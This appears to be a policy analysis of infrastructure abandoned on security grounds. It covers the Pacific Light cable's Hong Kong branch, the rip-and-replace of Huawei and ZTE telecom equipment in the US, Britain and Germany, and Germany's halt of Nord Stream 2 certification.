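On 17 June 2020, Team Telecom advised the FCC to refuse the Hong Kong connection. Team Telecom is a group of American security agencies, led by the Justice Department, that reviews foreign involvement in American telecommunications. It had advised the FCC informally for some time before President Trump formally established it that April. The FCC makes the final decision, but it had deferred to the group on security before.

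The U.S. Department of Justice's *Team Telecom Recommends that the FCC Deny Pacific Light Cable Network* bases the recommendation partly on general concerns about China. The Chinese government had made sustained efforts to obtain the personal data of millions of Americans, new intelligence and cybersecurity laws had widened its access to data, and undersea cables now carried much more data worth collecting.

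Team Telecom also objected to the owners. It cited Dr. Peng's relationship with Chinese intelligence and security services, doubts about whether the company had obeyed American law in earlier acquisitions, and PLDC's connections to the state-owned carrier China Unicom.

Team Telecom's remaining objection was to the route. It expected such a fast, large cable to draw American traffic bound for other parts of Asia through Hong Kong. That would help Beijing make the city the region's dominant hub, and would expose the traffic to collection at the landing station, where the cable comes ashore. Selling PLDC to an acceptable buyer would have resolved the objection to the owners, but the landing station would still have been in Hong Kong.

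PLDC replied on 20 August that the allegations were "inaccurate, misleading and misplaced", and that the agencies had no apparent reason for them except the company's nationality and its Chinese shareholder. Caixin's *L.A.-Hong Kong Internet Cable Sits Unused After U.S. Flags Security Threat* (2020) quotes the filing. A Reuters investigation, published in the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo, quotes a submission of the same date that called the decision "a referendum on China", but attributes it to Google and Meta (then Facebook).

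PLDC was right that the public case was short on specifics. Devin DeBacker, a senior member of Team Telecom, told Reuters that China did use undersea cables for spying but declined to give examples. Outsiders had to judge the danger mostly from what China could do and had done elsewhere. But a government that waited for proof of spying would have to let the spying happen first.

### Saving the American parts

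Google had begun separating from its Hong Kong partner before the recommendation came out. In January 2020, it asked to operate only its own fibre to Taiwan (FCC.report, 2020). The FCC allowed this in April for six months, under a provisional security agreement that also committed Google to look for a wider range of connection points in Asia.

On 27 August 2020 the three companies withdrew their original application. Dr. Peng told Caixin that it had requested the withdrawal. Google and Facebook filed a new application the same day, covering only Taiwan and the Philippines. The FCC therefore never ruled on the Hong Kong branch, although later accounts often say that the government denied the cable a licence.

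*Application for a Cable Landing License* (2020), filed by the cable's holders, Google's subsidiary GU Holdings and Facebook's subsidiary Edge USA, describes the Hong Kong path as "already built" but disconnected. Google controls the American end of the four fibre pairs belonging to Pacific Light Data Communication (PLDC) and promised to keep them from serving Hong Kong. Underwater junctions send all the traffic on the other two pairs to Taiwan or the Philippines.

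The FCC granted the final licence on 26 January 2022 (FCC, 2022), after Google and Meta signed security agreements with the Justice, Defense and Homeland Security departments. The agreements forbid the two companies from using the disconnected segment or giving PLDC access to the cable. The FCC can end the licence if either company breaks its agreement.

The licensed trunk is 11,806 kilometres long, so the abandoned stretch to Hong Kong is only about 1,000 kilometres. But PLDC's four fibre pairs are dark all the way across the Pacific. Each pair can carry 24 terabits a second, so 96 of the cable's 144 terabits a second are unused. The owners have kept more than nine-tenths of the cable's length in use but only a third of its capacity.

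The Hong Kong branch was much easier to give up because the rest of the cable could be saved. The danger came from one landing station and one owner, and Google and Facebook could drop both and still have two working branches. Without that option, they might have fought for the original plan. LILCO had no similar compromise available, because a reactor can't be split into a dangerous part to abandon and a safe part to run.

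### Who lost the money

Caixin reports a projected cost of $400 million for the entire cable, but no figure for the Hong Kong branch alone seems to have been published. Allocating the total by length gives about $30 million for the last 1,000 kilometres, but that ignores PLDC's idle fibre in the rest of the cable. If the partners paid in proportion to the fibre they owned, PLDC's share was about $267 million.

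In February 2022 Dr. Peng announced that it was selling PLDC for $160 million, at a loss of 1.72 billion yuan, or $272 million. The company told investors that it had almost no chance of getting an American licence, according to Quartz. The price and the loss add up to $432 million, more than the projected cost of the whole cable, so the loss probably includes other items, such as a premium Dr. Peng paid for PLDC or interest on borrowed money.

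The buyer was a six-month-old British Virgin Islands company with $50,000 of registered capital, and a Canadian firm that manages family wealth was funding the purchase. Alan Mauldin of TeleGeography, a telecommunications research company, told Quartz that he didn't really understand why anyone would buy the stake. Capacity's *Chinese investor sells stake in Hong Kong-US cable for $160m* (2022) reports that a Hong Kong brokerage held more than 95% of PLDC's shares as security, so the sale still faced obstacles. Some observers thought a new owner might run the Hong Kong end as a separate cable.

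Prothom Alo reports that delays and rerouting on Pacific Light and a second cable cost Google, Meta and Amazon tens of millions of dollars each. Most of the known loss fell on a Chinese company, so refusing the branch would have looked inexpensive to a government that counted only American losses. PLDC also had no operating approval, and the owners of Zwentendorf and Barnwell had lost in court for the same reason.

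The latest public account of the branch's condition appears to be the March 2023 Reuters investigation, in which two people involved in the project said it was lying abandoned on the ocean floor. The FCC's *Cable Landing Licenses Granted since 2016* still lists only Taiwan and the Philippines as the cable's destinations. The branch is closer to mothballed than dismantled, since nobody has taken it apart and the 2020 application left room for "future authorization". But an owner with no prospect of a licence has little reason to maintain it, and it may be decaying much as the plant at Barnwell did.

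### What blocking one cable achieved

*About That PLCN Delay* (Mauldin, 2020) lists three cables that connected the United States and China before Pacific Light: Trans-Pacific Express, in service since 2008; Asia-America Gateway, which opened in 2009 and lands in Hong Kong; and New Cross Pacific. The Justice Department called Pacific Light the first direct connection between the United States and Hong Kong. That is true only if Asia-America Gateway doesn't count as direct because it also lands in Guam and Hawaii. Data could also reach China through a cable to Japan and then a second one within Asia.

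The decision could do almost nothing to protect data that Americans were sending to Hong Kong or mainland China, since it would arrive by another route, but it could protect data bound for other places. A file going from California to Singapore doesn't need to pass through Hong Kong, but it might if the fastest or cheapest cable landed there. Team Telecom's strongest argument was therefore the one about the route.

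Yung (2021), in *Trans-Pacific Cable Chaos, Shifting Asian Hubs*, reports that Hong Kong used 118 terabits a second of international bandwidth in 2020, most of it on cables within Asia. PLDC's four fiber pairs could have carried another 96 terabits a second directly from Los Angeles. They would not have been full at first, but Pacific Light would have been a major addition to Hong Kong's international capacity.

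Team Telecom said circumstances had changed since the government accepted New Cross Pacific in 2017. It cited new concerns about Chinese data theft, the new Chinese laws and the growing value of what cables carried. Beijing was also reducing Hong Kong's autonomy. DeBacker said a landing there would give Chinese agencies "a physical access point in what is effectively Chinese territory".

These are reasonable grounds for changing a policy, but they apply equally to the cables already in service. The order that formalised Team Telecom let it review existing licences, but it is much easier to refuse a cable that nobody uses yet than to switch off one with customers.

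If the aim was to stop Hong Kong from being a hub, the decision had little effect. The city had become one with only one trans-Pacific cable. In 2023 TeleGeography found that internet transit in Hong Kong was still among the cheapest in Asia. Another cable landed there in May 2026, with a planned capacity of over 325 terabits a second and branches to Singapore and four other countries, according to Malay Mail's *China Telecom Leads ALC Submarine Cable Landing in Hong Kong* (2026).

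The larger effect was on where American companies built their next cables. In April 2021 Facebook, Google and other partners announced two new trans-Pacific cables, Bifrost and Echo, which would go to Singapore and Indonesia and avoid Hong Kong. A paper from the Hoover Institution argues that new routes can make the whole network harder to disrupt. The diversion may therefore have helped security for reasons unrelated to spying, although the 96 terabits of idle capacity count against that benefit.

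Hong Kong's government said it was disappointed by the recommendation, which it believed also harmed American investors (*Hong Kong govt disappointed with US cable recommendation*, The Star, 2020). Beijing later used a similar security argument against another cable. Two consultants told Reuters that China had delayed a licence for a South China Sea cable, in which Meta was an investor, because the Japanese manufacturer might insert spying equipment. The manufacturer denied doing this.

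### Other cables and stricter rules

The owners of three more planned cables between Hong Kong and American territory withdrew their applications: Bay to Bay Express in September 2020, Hong Kong-Guam in November, and Hong Kong-Americas in March 2021.

Amazon, Meta and the state-owned China Mobile were building a cable called Bay to Bay Express between Singapore, Hong Kong and California. Ships had laid almost all of it when China Mobile left the project. The American partners renamed it CAP-1 and planned for it to end in the Philippines. Its Hong Kong section, like Pacific Light's, lay unused on the seabed in 2023.

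The FCC has since turned parts of this case-by-case policy into general rules. In 2025 it barred undersea cable systems from using equipment or services from companies on its list of security threats. It also proposed to license the operators of terminal equipment, which connects a cable to networks on land. Trade groups objected, as did the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which had filed Team Telecom's recommendation against Pacific Light. Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA not Sold on New Licensing for Subsea Cable Terminals* (2026) describes the dispute.

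The FCC adopted the licensing requirement anyway on 25 June 2026. According to Telecompaper's *FCC approves fast-track process for vetted subsea cable operators*, it also created faster approval for operators that the security agencies have already vetted. The changes will make it harder for Chinese companies to supply equipment and easier for companies such as Google and Meta to get licences. ChinaTechNews.com's *FCC Tightens Grasp on Submarine Cable Oversight Amid Rising Security Concerns* (2026) reports that China's Ministry of Commerce condemned the changes. The state-run Global Times had already accused Washington of treating ordinary commercial purchases as geopolitical risks in *Politicizing submarine cables will limit US digital growth* (2026).

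General rules should leave fewer finished cables idle, because companies can learn which suppliers are unacceptable before they spend anything. The rules protect a cable already in service less, since Team Telecom can still reopen its licence if relations with the country at the other end get worse.

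## Removing Huawei and ZTE equipment from working networks

Nobody depended on the Hong Kong branch of the Pacific Light cable when its owners gave it up. Mobile and broadband networks are much harder to give up because customers use them constantly. A carrier that has to remove a supplier's equipment must build a replacement, move its customers to it and then dismantle the old equipment, a process the industry calls rip-and-replace.

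Since 2020 the United States and Britain have ordered carriers to remove equipment made by the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Huawei is the world's largest maker of telecom network equipment, and ZTE is a smaller, partly state-owned rival. Germany has asked its carriers to remove less, and the European Union is considering asking for more. The American government is paying for the work, which is more than two years behind schedule. Britain is not paying for removal, but it gave its carriers over seven years to finish.

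### The case against the two suppliers

A mobile network has two main parts, the access network and the core. The access network consists mostly of base stations, the radio equipment on towers that communicates with phones. The core consists of the computers that identify subscribers and route their calls and data. Anyone who controls the core can copy traffic, see who is calling whom, or shut the service down.

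Suppliers have unusual power over both parts because they help maintain the equipment and keep updating its software. Inspecting the equipment today therefore cannot guarantee that next month's update will be safe. A 2017 Chinese law requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work, so Western governments fear that Beijing could order Huawei or ZTE to spy on a network, or to disable it during a war. Both companies deny being a threat. Huawei says that its employees own it, that no government has ever asked it to build a secret way into its products, and that it would refuse if asked.

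There is little public evidence that either company has spied through its equipment. This is the main complaint in Techdirt's *Congress Still Trying To Fund Plan To Rip Huawei Gear Out* (2024), which is hostile to the American policy. The best technical evidence comes from Britain. Huawei paid for a centre there where security-cleared staff examined its code, and in 2019 the centre's oversight board reported serious and systematic defects in the company's software engineering. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre did not think the Chinese state had caused them. Hackers from anywhere can exploit bad code, so the finding was a good reason to distrust Huawei's products, but it did not show that Beijing had tampered with them.

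CNN reported in 2022 that the FBI had investigated Huawei equipment on towers near military bases in the rural American Midwest and concluded that the equipment could capture and disrupt restricted military communications, including some used to control nuclear weapons. CNN could not establish whether anyone had used it that way. Huawei replied that its equipment worked only on commercial frequencies and that American regulators had certified it. Viaero, the Colorado company that was the main carrier in the area, has still not finished removing its Huawei equipment.

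Late in 2024 American officials disclosed that Chinese hackers had broken into at least nine telecom companies, including AT&T and Verizon, both of which had hardly any Huawei equipment. The break-ins made it more believable that Beijing wanted this kind of access, but they also showed that it could get in without Huawei's help, so removing Huawei equipment would protect Americans less than supporters of the removal hoped. Congress seems to have responded mainly to the first point, and within weeks it approved the money that the removal programme lacked.

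### An American order with two-fifths of the money

The Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act became law on 12 March 2020. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program* (2025), the Act required the FCC to list equipment that threatened national security and to set up a fund for replacing it. The FCC named Huawei and ZTE as national security threats that June. Most of the affected carriers were small rural companies that had bought Chinese equipment because it was cheap.

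In September 2020 the FCC published the carriers' own estimate that the work would cost about $1.8 billion, and in December Congress appropriated $1.9 billion. But after carriers submitted detailed applications, the FCC approved costs of $4.98 billion, $3.08 billion more than Congress had appropriated, according to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026).

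In July 2022 the FCC therefore offered each small carrier 39.5% of its approved costs, but the law still required participating carriers to remove all the listed equipment. A carrier could start the work and hope that Congress would fund the rest, or it could wait and miss its deadline. In 2024 the FCC's chairwoman, Jessica Rosenworcel, told Congress that 40% of the participants said they could not finish without more money.

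The funding gap lasted almost three years. A law signed on 23 December 2024 let the FCC borrow up to $3.08 billion, according to the FCC's *Wireline Competition Bureau and Office of Managing Director Announce Additional Congressional Funding* (2024). The FCC borrowed the full amount from the Treasury in March 2025 and increased funding to 100% of approved costs for every active carrier with two million customers or fewer. It made the first of these payments on 8 May 2025, which gave those carriers until 8 May 2026 to finish removing the equipment. Level 3, a larger company that had received nothing in 2022, got the remaining money. This covered 29.79% of its costs, and it has until May 2027 to finish.

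Taxpayers provided the original $1.9 billion. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Grants 26 Rip and Replace Extensions* reports that the FCC must repay the loan from an auction of wireless licences. The public pays for that part too, because the government could have spent the auction money on something else. The replacement takes the carriers some time and trouble, but they get a new network, which is a much better deal than the owners of Barnwell got.

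By 29 May 2026 the FCC had approved $1.49 billion in claims, or 30% of the approved costs. That is less than Congress had appropriated in 2020, even though new money had arrived a year earlier. The shortage still mattered, because each carrier had its own ceiling, and one that had used up its 39.5% could not draw on what another had left unspent. Claims also lag behind spending, since carriers claim money back only after running up the costs and have 120 days after their deadline to send in the last invoices. The final bill may still come in well below $4.98 billion.

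### What the completion counts measure

The FCC has approved 126 applications from small carriers, and each application covers a project. Its published totals seem to show the number of completed projects falling, from 14 in July 2024 to 13 in December 2025.

The total fell because the FCC stopped counting most of the older certificates, not because anyone had put Huawei equipment back. The FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Seventh Report* (2025) explains in a footnote that carriers that had certified their work as complete before the new funding could now claim for additional work, and those that did had to certify again when they finished. The FCC therefore kept a carrier in the total only if it had certified and passed its final checks before the new funding came, or had certified afterwards.

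| Date | Projects | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 14 | Certified complete while carriers had partial funding |
| December 2025 | 13 | Certificates that still counted after the new funding |
| December 2025 | about 26 (21%) | FCC estimate, including finished work not yet certified |
| June 2026 | 53 (42%) | Certified complete |
| June 2026 | 12 | Certified and through the final checks |

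The rise from 13 to 53 in six months exaggerates how much work carriers did in that time. By December 2025, 23 carriers had told the FCC they were finished but had not yet sent in the certificate, so part of the increase was paperwork. The better comparison is between 21% and 42%, which still means that the share of completed projects doubled. (Even the 21% is a little odd. Adding the 23 carriers to the 13 certificates gives 36, or 29% of the total, and the FCC does not explain the difference.)

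The official count also understates how much of the risky equipment has gone, because a carrier can certify completion only after it has removed, replaced and disposed of the old equipment. Advantage Cellular had removed everything by April 2026 but was still waiting for three pieces of new equipment. Flat Wireless had destroyed all its Huawei equipment but had not finished installing its new network. At least six carriers that asked for more time that spring were no longer running any of the banned equipment, so the security goal had been met in their networks even though their projects were unfinished.

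### Birds' nests and barges

The FCC's order *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026) gave 27 carriers more time on 65 projects a week before the May deadline. To qualify, a carrier had to show that the delay was not its fault. The FCC named the strongest reason in each case, and sorting the projects by that reason shows fairly well what was still delaying the work.

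| Main reason accepted by the FCC | Carriers | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Late equipment, software or disposal services | 13 | 36 |
| Permits, leases and other approvals | 7 | 16 |
| Getting into customers' premises | 2 | 8 |
| Weather and remote sites | 3 | 3 |
| FCC had suspended payments | 2 | 2 |

Viaero alone accounts for 22 of the 36 projects in the top row, so the table reflects that company's situation more than supply chains in general. Most carriers also gave several reasons, but the FCC discussed only one.

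Individual cases show why removing equipment from a working network takes so long. Gogo, which provides internet access to aircraft, cannot run its old and new networks at the same time, so it has to switch the whole country over at once. Its software was also many months late. Point Broadband had to replace boxes in the homes of 1,500 customers before it could remove the Huawei routers those boxes connected to, and some customers were slow to let anyone in. Union Telephone needed permits for 115 sites on government and tribal land. A typical permit took 15 months, but some took 30 or 51.

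In Alaska, one carrier had to ship its equipment on barges that run only in the warmer months, and another flew materials to its towers by helicopter. Pine Belt Cellular could not work on one tower until at least October because a migratory bird had nested on it.

The long wait for funding also delayed purchases until a year when some electronics were scarce. Viaero needed power distribution units, which were in short supply because AI data centre builders wanted them too, and WorldCell could not get servers because of a worldwide shortage of memory chips. About 35% of the 80 status reports that carriers filed most recently before June 2026 mentioned trouble getting equipment, up from 17% in the FCC's previous report.

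In May, the FCC said it expected nobody to need another extension. In June, it gave four more carriers extra time (Neenan, 2026, *FCC Grants Four More Rip and Replace Extensions*). One of them, Eltopia, said late payments from the FCC were holding up an equipment shipment. In September, the FCC's *Streamlined Resolution of Requests* (2026) granted further extensions to four carriers that had already had one. NfinityLink, which had also suffered a ransomware attack, now has until March 2027.

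Most of the others had until 8 November 2026. Viaero had the same deadline, but in March it had promised only to remove its Huawei equipment by the end of the year. More than six years after Congress passed the Act, Viaero's towers may therefore still carry equipment that the FBI reportedly considered a danger to nuclear communications.

### Checking that the equipment has gone

A carrier that has removed a Huawei radio could sell it or leave it in a warehouse. The FCC's contractor therefore visits every carrier in the reimbursement program to confirm that it has destroyed the equipment and spent the money as intended. Under the timetable in the FCC's *Wireline Competition Bureau Reminds Rip-and-Replace Program Recipients of the Necessary Steps* (2026), the visit usually comes after the carrier has claimed its last reimbursement.

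Checking compliance is easier here than it was for inspectors in South Africa, because the FCC has lists of the equipment and controls the money. A carrier that breaks the rules and does not fix the violation has to repay everything it received. But the fines so far have been tiny. In May 2026, three weeks after giving Stealth Communications more time to finish, the FCC proposed fining the company $14,000 for twice refusing to let the contractor in. Law360's *Utah Broadband Settles FCC Probe Over Lost Huawei Gear* describes a provider that could not confirm it had properly destroyed its equipment and agreed to pay $11,000.

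The programme also covers only the carriers that applied to it. *House probe finds gaps in U.S. effort to remove Chinese telecom risks* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a congressional investigation found Chinese telecom companies still had footholds in American networks. Completing all 126 projects would not remove all Chinese equipment from the country's networks.

### Britain changes its mind in six months

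On 28 January 2020 the British government decided to allow Huawei a limited role in the country's 5G networks. It called the company a high-risk supplier, barred it from the core of the networks and capped its share of the access network at 35%. The National Cyber Security Centre thought it could manage the remaining risk, partly because it had been examining Huawei's products for years.

The government reversed this decision on 14 July. It banned operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of 2020 and required them to remove what they had by the end of 2027. The official reason was a change in American export rules in May, which stopped chipmakers anywhere from using American tools to make Huawei's chips. Huawei would have to redesign its products around other components, and the NCSC no longer believed it could vouch for those products.

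Britain had not caught Huawei spying between January and July. The United States had made Huawei's equipment harder to trust by cutting off its suppliers, and for over a year it had been pressing Britain to exclude the company. The government also faced opposition from its own MPs, 38 of whom had voted against it over Huawei in March, cutting its usual majority of about 80 to 24. It is hard to say how much each of these mattered, but the American rules at least gave ministers a respectable technical reason to give way.

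Oliver Dowden, the minister responsible, told parliament that all the restrictions together would delay 5G by two to three years and cost up to £2 billion. The government offered the operators no compensation, so they and their shareholders paid, along with any customers they could pass the cost on to. The government set aside £250 million to encourage new suppliers, but this did not cover removing old equipment. BT, the largest operator, had estimated that the January cap would cost it about £500 million over five years, and said in July that it could absorb the full removal within the same sum.

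BT could be relaxed because the government had given it almost seven and a half years, close to the deadline it wanted. The day before the announcement, its chief executive, Philip Jansen, had said that BT would ideally have seven years and that moving too fast could cause outages.

Critics asked why equipment dangerous enough to ban could stay in use until 2027. The delay suggests that ministers did not expect an attack soon, but a ban with a slow removal could still make sense. Banning new purchases immediately stopped the country from becoming more dependent on Huawei, and removing the existing equipment slowly would still help if the main danger was a crisis with China some years away.

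The policy had no specific legal force for more than two years. Parliament passed the Telecommunications (Security) Act in November 2021, and in October 2022 the government sent legally binding directions to 35 companies. An operator that disobeys can be fined up to 10% of its turnover. The directions kept the 2027 date but moved the deadline for removing Huawei equipment from the network core from January to December 2023, because the pandemic and supply problems had slowed the work.

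BT missed the new date as well. It had moved its 4G and 5G customers to a different core by then, but some older 2G and 3G services stayed on Huawei equipment for a few more months. The important test will be replacing the base stations, which are far more numerous than the core computers. Operators have until 31 December 2027 to do this.

### Germany keeps the radios, for now

Germany depends more on Huawei than Britain did. One consultancy estimated that Chinese companies had supplied 59% of Germany's 5G access network by 2022. The government spent years discussing a ban, and in July 2024 it signed contracts with the three established operators, Deutsche Telekom, Vodafone and Telefónica. The operators promised to have no critical Huawei or ZTE components in their 5G cores by the end of 2026, and to replace the Chinese software that manages the access network by the end of 2029.

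The antennas and base stations could stay. This kept the operators' costs low, especially as they had already chosen other suppliers for their cores. The reasoning was that a radio is less dangerous if its manufacturer does not run the software that controls it. This holds only up to a point, because the base station still contains the manufacturer's own software and needs updates.

The agreement has not settled the matter. *L'Allemagne envisage d'élargir les restrictions visant les équipements chinois* (Semlali, 2026) summarises a *Handelsblatt* report that the German regulator is considering classing 5G base stations as sensitive components for the first time, which could lead to a ban on Chinese ones. Operators cannot easily swap individual parts, because Huawei and ZTE sell integrated systems whose components often do not work with those of other companies. The Interior Ministry also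 wants to keep such suppliers out of critical parts of 6G networks. Excluding them from the start would be much cheaper than removing them later.

In 2020 the European Union recommended a set of 5G security measures to its members, but by mid-2023 only ten of the 27 had used them to restrict risky suppliers. In January 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed revising the Cybersecurity Act to make removal mandatory. Mobile operators would have three years to remove key components from high-risk suppliers once the EU had published a list of those suppliers.

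That was still only a proposal in November 2026, and the operators were fighting it. Euronews' *European telecoms execs push back against planned Huawei crackdown* (2026) covered their objections in September, and in November Deutsche Telekom urged the German government to resist, according to Seyfferth's *Telekom fordert Widerstand gegen den Cyber Security Act* (2026). Member states are also divided. Spain has decided to keep Huawei in its mobile networks while Germany prepares to expel it, according to El Español's *Alemania allana el camino para expulsar a Huawei* (2026), which describes them as the two EU countries most exposed to Chinese suppliers.

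Much of the argument is about cost. Xinhua's *Austrian operators warn of costs, long timelines* (2026), from China's state news agency, quotes an estimate by the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, that replacement could cost European operators up to €40 billion. The Austrian operator Drei, which has several thousand mobile sites, said it alone would need to invest several hundred million euros. Both the operators and Xinhua have an interest in publicizing high estimates. But early estimates can also be too low. American carriers' first estimate was only about a third of what they later asked for.

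### How much of the delay was about money

| Country | Government money for removal | Deadline | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Up to $4.98 billion | July 2024 at the latest, now November 2026 for most | 53 of 126 projects certified by June |
| Britain | None | Core by end of 2023, all 5G by end of 2027 | BT finished its core a few months late |
| Germany | None | Core by end of 2026, management software by end of 2029 | Base stations may stay, but a ban is under discussion |

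Britain has come closer to its timetable than the United States without spending public money on removal. The American subsidies may still have been needed, because many of the participants were tiny, whereas the British operators were large companies that could borrow. The late British deadline also saved operators a lot of money by letting them use equipment for most of its life before removing it, which is possible only if a government can tolerate the danger for that long. Suppose a base station costs £100,000, lasts ten years, and went into service in mid-2018. Scrapping it in mid-2020 throws away eight years of use, worth £80,000. Scrapping it at the end of 2027 throws away six months, worth £5,000.

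The American programme is the best evidence of how a shortage of money affects removal, because its funding covered 39.5% of carriers' costs at first and all of them later. Carriers originally had a year from July 2022 to get their first payment and another year to finish the work. They should therefore have finished by July 2024, and finishing in November 2026 would be 28 months late.

Suppose that the carriers had done 39.5% of the work by May 2025, in line with their funding, and did the other 60.5% in the following 18 months. At that pace, the whole job would take about 30 months. With full funding from the start, they would have finished in January 2025, six months late. The shortage of money would account for the other 22 months of the 28-month delay, or about four-fifths of it.

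This is a rough estimate, and it depends heavily on when the carriers finish. If the remaining work takes until May 2027, the same calculation gives 40 months for the whole job. Full funding would then have left the programme 16 months late instead of 34, so the funding shortage would explain only about half the delay. The estimate also assumes that carriers could have worked as fast in 2022 as in 2025, and that partial funding bought a proportionate amount of work. If a carrier with 39.5% of the money got less than 39.5% of the work done, which seems likely, the estimate understates the effect of the shortage.

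Lack of money causes very little of the remaining delay. By December 2025, carriers no longer cited it as an obstacle. In the May 2026 order, suspended payments were the main reason for extending only 2 of the 65 projects that received extensions. Full funding has not sped up permits or increased the number of crews qualified to climb towers. Even a government that paid in full from the first day should probably expect to take two or three years to remove a supplier's equipment from a few dozen small networks.

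The FCC must report to Congress every 180 days, so its next report is due in mid-December 2026. That report should show how many carriers met the November deadline, and so whether four-fifths or a half is the more accurate figure.

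## Nord Stream 2: a finished pipeline refused permission to operate

On 22 February 2022, two days before Russia invaded Ukraine, the German government halted the approval of Nord Stream 2, a gas pipeline under the Baltic Sea completed five months earlier. It had not yet supplied any customers, so Germany could give it up without the slow replacement work that American carriers faced with their Huawei equipment. The halt looked easy to reverse at first, because the government had only withdrawn one document, but American sanctions, sabotage and two EU measures have since made reversing it much harder.

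### The pipeline and its owner

Nord Stream 2 has two parallel lines, each about 1,230 kilometres long, running from Russia to the German coast near Greifswald. Together they could carry 55 billion cubic metres of gas a year. They follow the route of an older pair, Nord Stream 1, which opened in 2011 and has the same capacity. Gazprom, Russia's state-owned gas company, owns Nord Stream 2 through a Swiss subsidiary, Nord Stream 2 AG. Five European companies (Engie, OMV, Shell, Uniper and Wintershall) reportedly financed about half the cost, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nord Stream 2 Natural Gas Pipeline to Germany Halted* (2022).

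Oil & Gas 360's *Suspension, sanctions, lawsuits*, a Reuters explainer from the day after the German decision, puts the pipeline's cost at $11 billion. Clean Energy Wire's *Nord Stream 2* gives the owner's figure of about €9.5 billion, then worth roughly the same.

### A business project or a means of coercion

For years the German government called Nord Stream 2 a purely commercial project. Germany was closing its nuclear and coal plants, Dutch gas production was falling, and a new pipeline would bring in more gas by a direct route. A 2017 study by the consultancy ewi found that the pipeline would lower European prices, because Europe would need less of the expensive liquefied gas that arrives by ship. Other researchers disputed the need for it. The think tank E3G concluded that existing pipelines and terminals could cover German demand even if power stations switched rapidly from coal to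 gas.

Opponents thought the pipeline threatened the security of both Germany and Ukraine. Russia already supplied about 40% of the EU's gas imports, and they feared a larger direct link would let Moscow threaten its customers with cut-offs or higher prices. It would also let Gazprom bypass Ukraine, which earned $2.1 billion from Russian gas transit in 2020. Gazprom sent about 56 billion cubic metres through Ukraine that year, almost exactly what Nord Stream 2 could carry.

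Some critics went further and argued that Russia would be less likely to attack a country that its gas had to cross. Götz doubted this in *Sanktionshebel Nord Stream 2*, an interview from late 2021. Russia had annexed Crimea in 2014, when 40% of Gazprom's western exports went through Ukraine. Götz said Russia had not feared that Ukraine would close the pipes, because Ukraine's own gas supply depended on them. The 2022 invasion partly supports his view, since Russia attacked while it still needed the Ukrainian route.

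Chancellor Angela Merkel conceded in April 2018 that political factors mattered too, but her government continued to support the pipeline. *Süddeutsche Zeitung* later reported on chancellery documents showing that Merkel had presented the government as neutral while taking several steps to increase the gas trade with Russia. By April 2021, *Nord Stream 2* (Westphal, 2021) described a dilemma between Germany's energy interests and its foreign policy, with no easy solution.

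By then supporters could also cite the money already invested. *Nord Stream 2* (2021), a paper by the German business lobby Wirtschaftsrat, makes the billions invested by Western companies its first heading. It reports that 2,300 of the 2,460 kilometres of pipe were in place and that the five companies had each put in almost €1 billion. That money was a sunk cost, so the better argument for finishing was that only 160 kilometres remained.

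### Why American sanctions delayed it but did not stop it

The US Congress passed sanctions laws against the project in 2017, 2019 and 2020. The 2019 law threatened to sanction companies that supplied ships for laying the pipe, which led Allseas, the Swiss company doing the work, to stop immediately in December 2019. Construction resumed a year later with a Russian ship, the *Fortuna*. The United States sanctioned the *Fortuna* in January 2021 and eventually 25 Russian-linked ships and companies in all, but Gazprom still finished the pipeline in September 2021.

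Sanctions of this kind work on companies that need American customers or banks, which presumably included Allseas but not the *Fortuna*'s owner. The United States could have sanctioned Nord Stream 2 AG itself, but President Biden waived those sanctions in May 2021. His officials doubted that more sanctions would stop a nearly finished pipeline, and they wanted German help in dealing with Russia.

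In July 2021 the United States and Germany reached a compromise. Germany promised to act against Russia if it used energy as a weapon or committed further aggression against Ukraine, including by limiting Russian energy exports to Europe. The promise did not explicitly include cancelling Nord Stream 2, and critics doubted that Germany would have the will to cancel it.

The delay may have mattered more than anyone expected. If Nord Stream 2 had been finished by the end of 2019, as originally planned, Germany might well have had two years of gas from it by February 2022. Stopping it would then have meant shutting off a pipeline in use, which Germany did not do with Nord Stream 1.

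### The step of 22 February 2022

EU rules require a gas pipeline's operator to be independent of the company that sells the gas, so that a dominant supplier can't use the pipeline to shut out competitors. In April 2019 the EU extended these rules to pipelines from outside its borders, as the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Nord Stream 2 gas pipeline* (2024) explains. Member states could exempt pipelines completed before 23 May 2019, but Nord Stream 2 was still under construction. Its operator therefore needed certification from the Bundesnetzagentur, the German energy regulator. Gazprom had already begun laying pipe when this approval became a requirement, whereas the owners of Barnwell had known from the start that they would need a licence.

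Because a foreign state controlled the operator, the German economy ministry first had to assess whether certification would endanger gas supplies to Germany or the EU. The regulator would then have four months to draft a decision, which it would send to the European Commission for an opinion before making it final.

The ministry sent the regulator a favourable assessment on 26 October 2021. Three weeks later the regulator suspended the certification procedure because it could certify only a company organised under German law, and Nord Stream 2 AG was Swiss (Bundesnetzagentur, *Certification procedure for Nord Stream 2 suspended*, 2021). The company decided to set up a German subsidiary for the German section alone, which was only about 5% of the pipeline's length (Kędzierski and Kardaś, *The Federal Network Agency suspends the process of certifying Nord Stream 2*, 2021). The regulator would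 resume the procedure once the subsidiary had the necessary assets and staff, and analysts expected a certificate in the second half of 2022.

The certification procedure had already stopped when Chancellor Olaf Scholz told the economy ministry to withdraw its assessment. Until then, the company could have restarted it by finishing the paperwork, but after the withdrawal only the ministry could, by issuing a new favourable assessment. The regulator said the same day that it could not certify the pipeline and that running it would be illegal.

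The ministry withdrew its finding that Nord Stream 2 was safe, but did not declare the pipeline dangerous. *The Nord Stream 2 project is frozen due to Russia's aggression*, an analysis by the Polish research institute OSW, noted that a negative assessment would have been a far more permanent obstacle, while this step left Germany free to reconsider. OSW suspected that fear of a lawsuit had shaped the choice. The Energy Charter Treaty lets energy companies seek compensation from governments whose policies damage their investments, and the pipeline's Swiss owner could use it. Germany would be harder to sue for updating an assessment than for punishing the owner.

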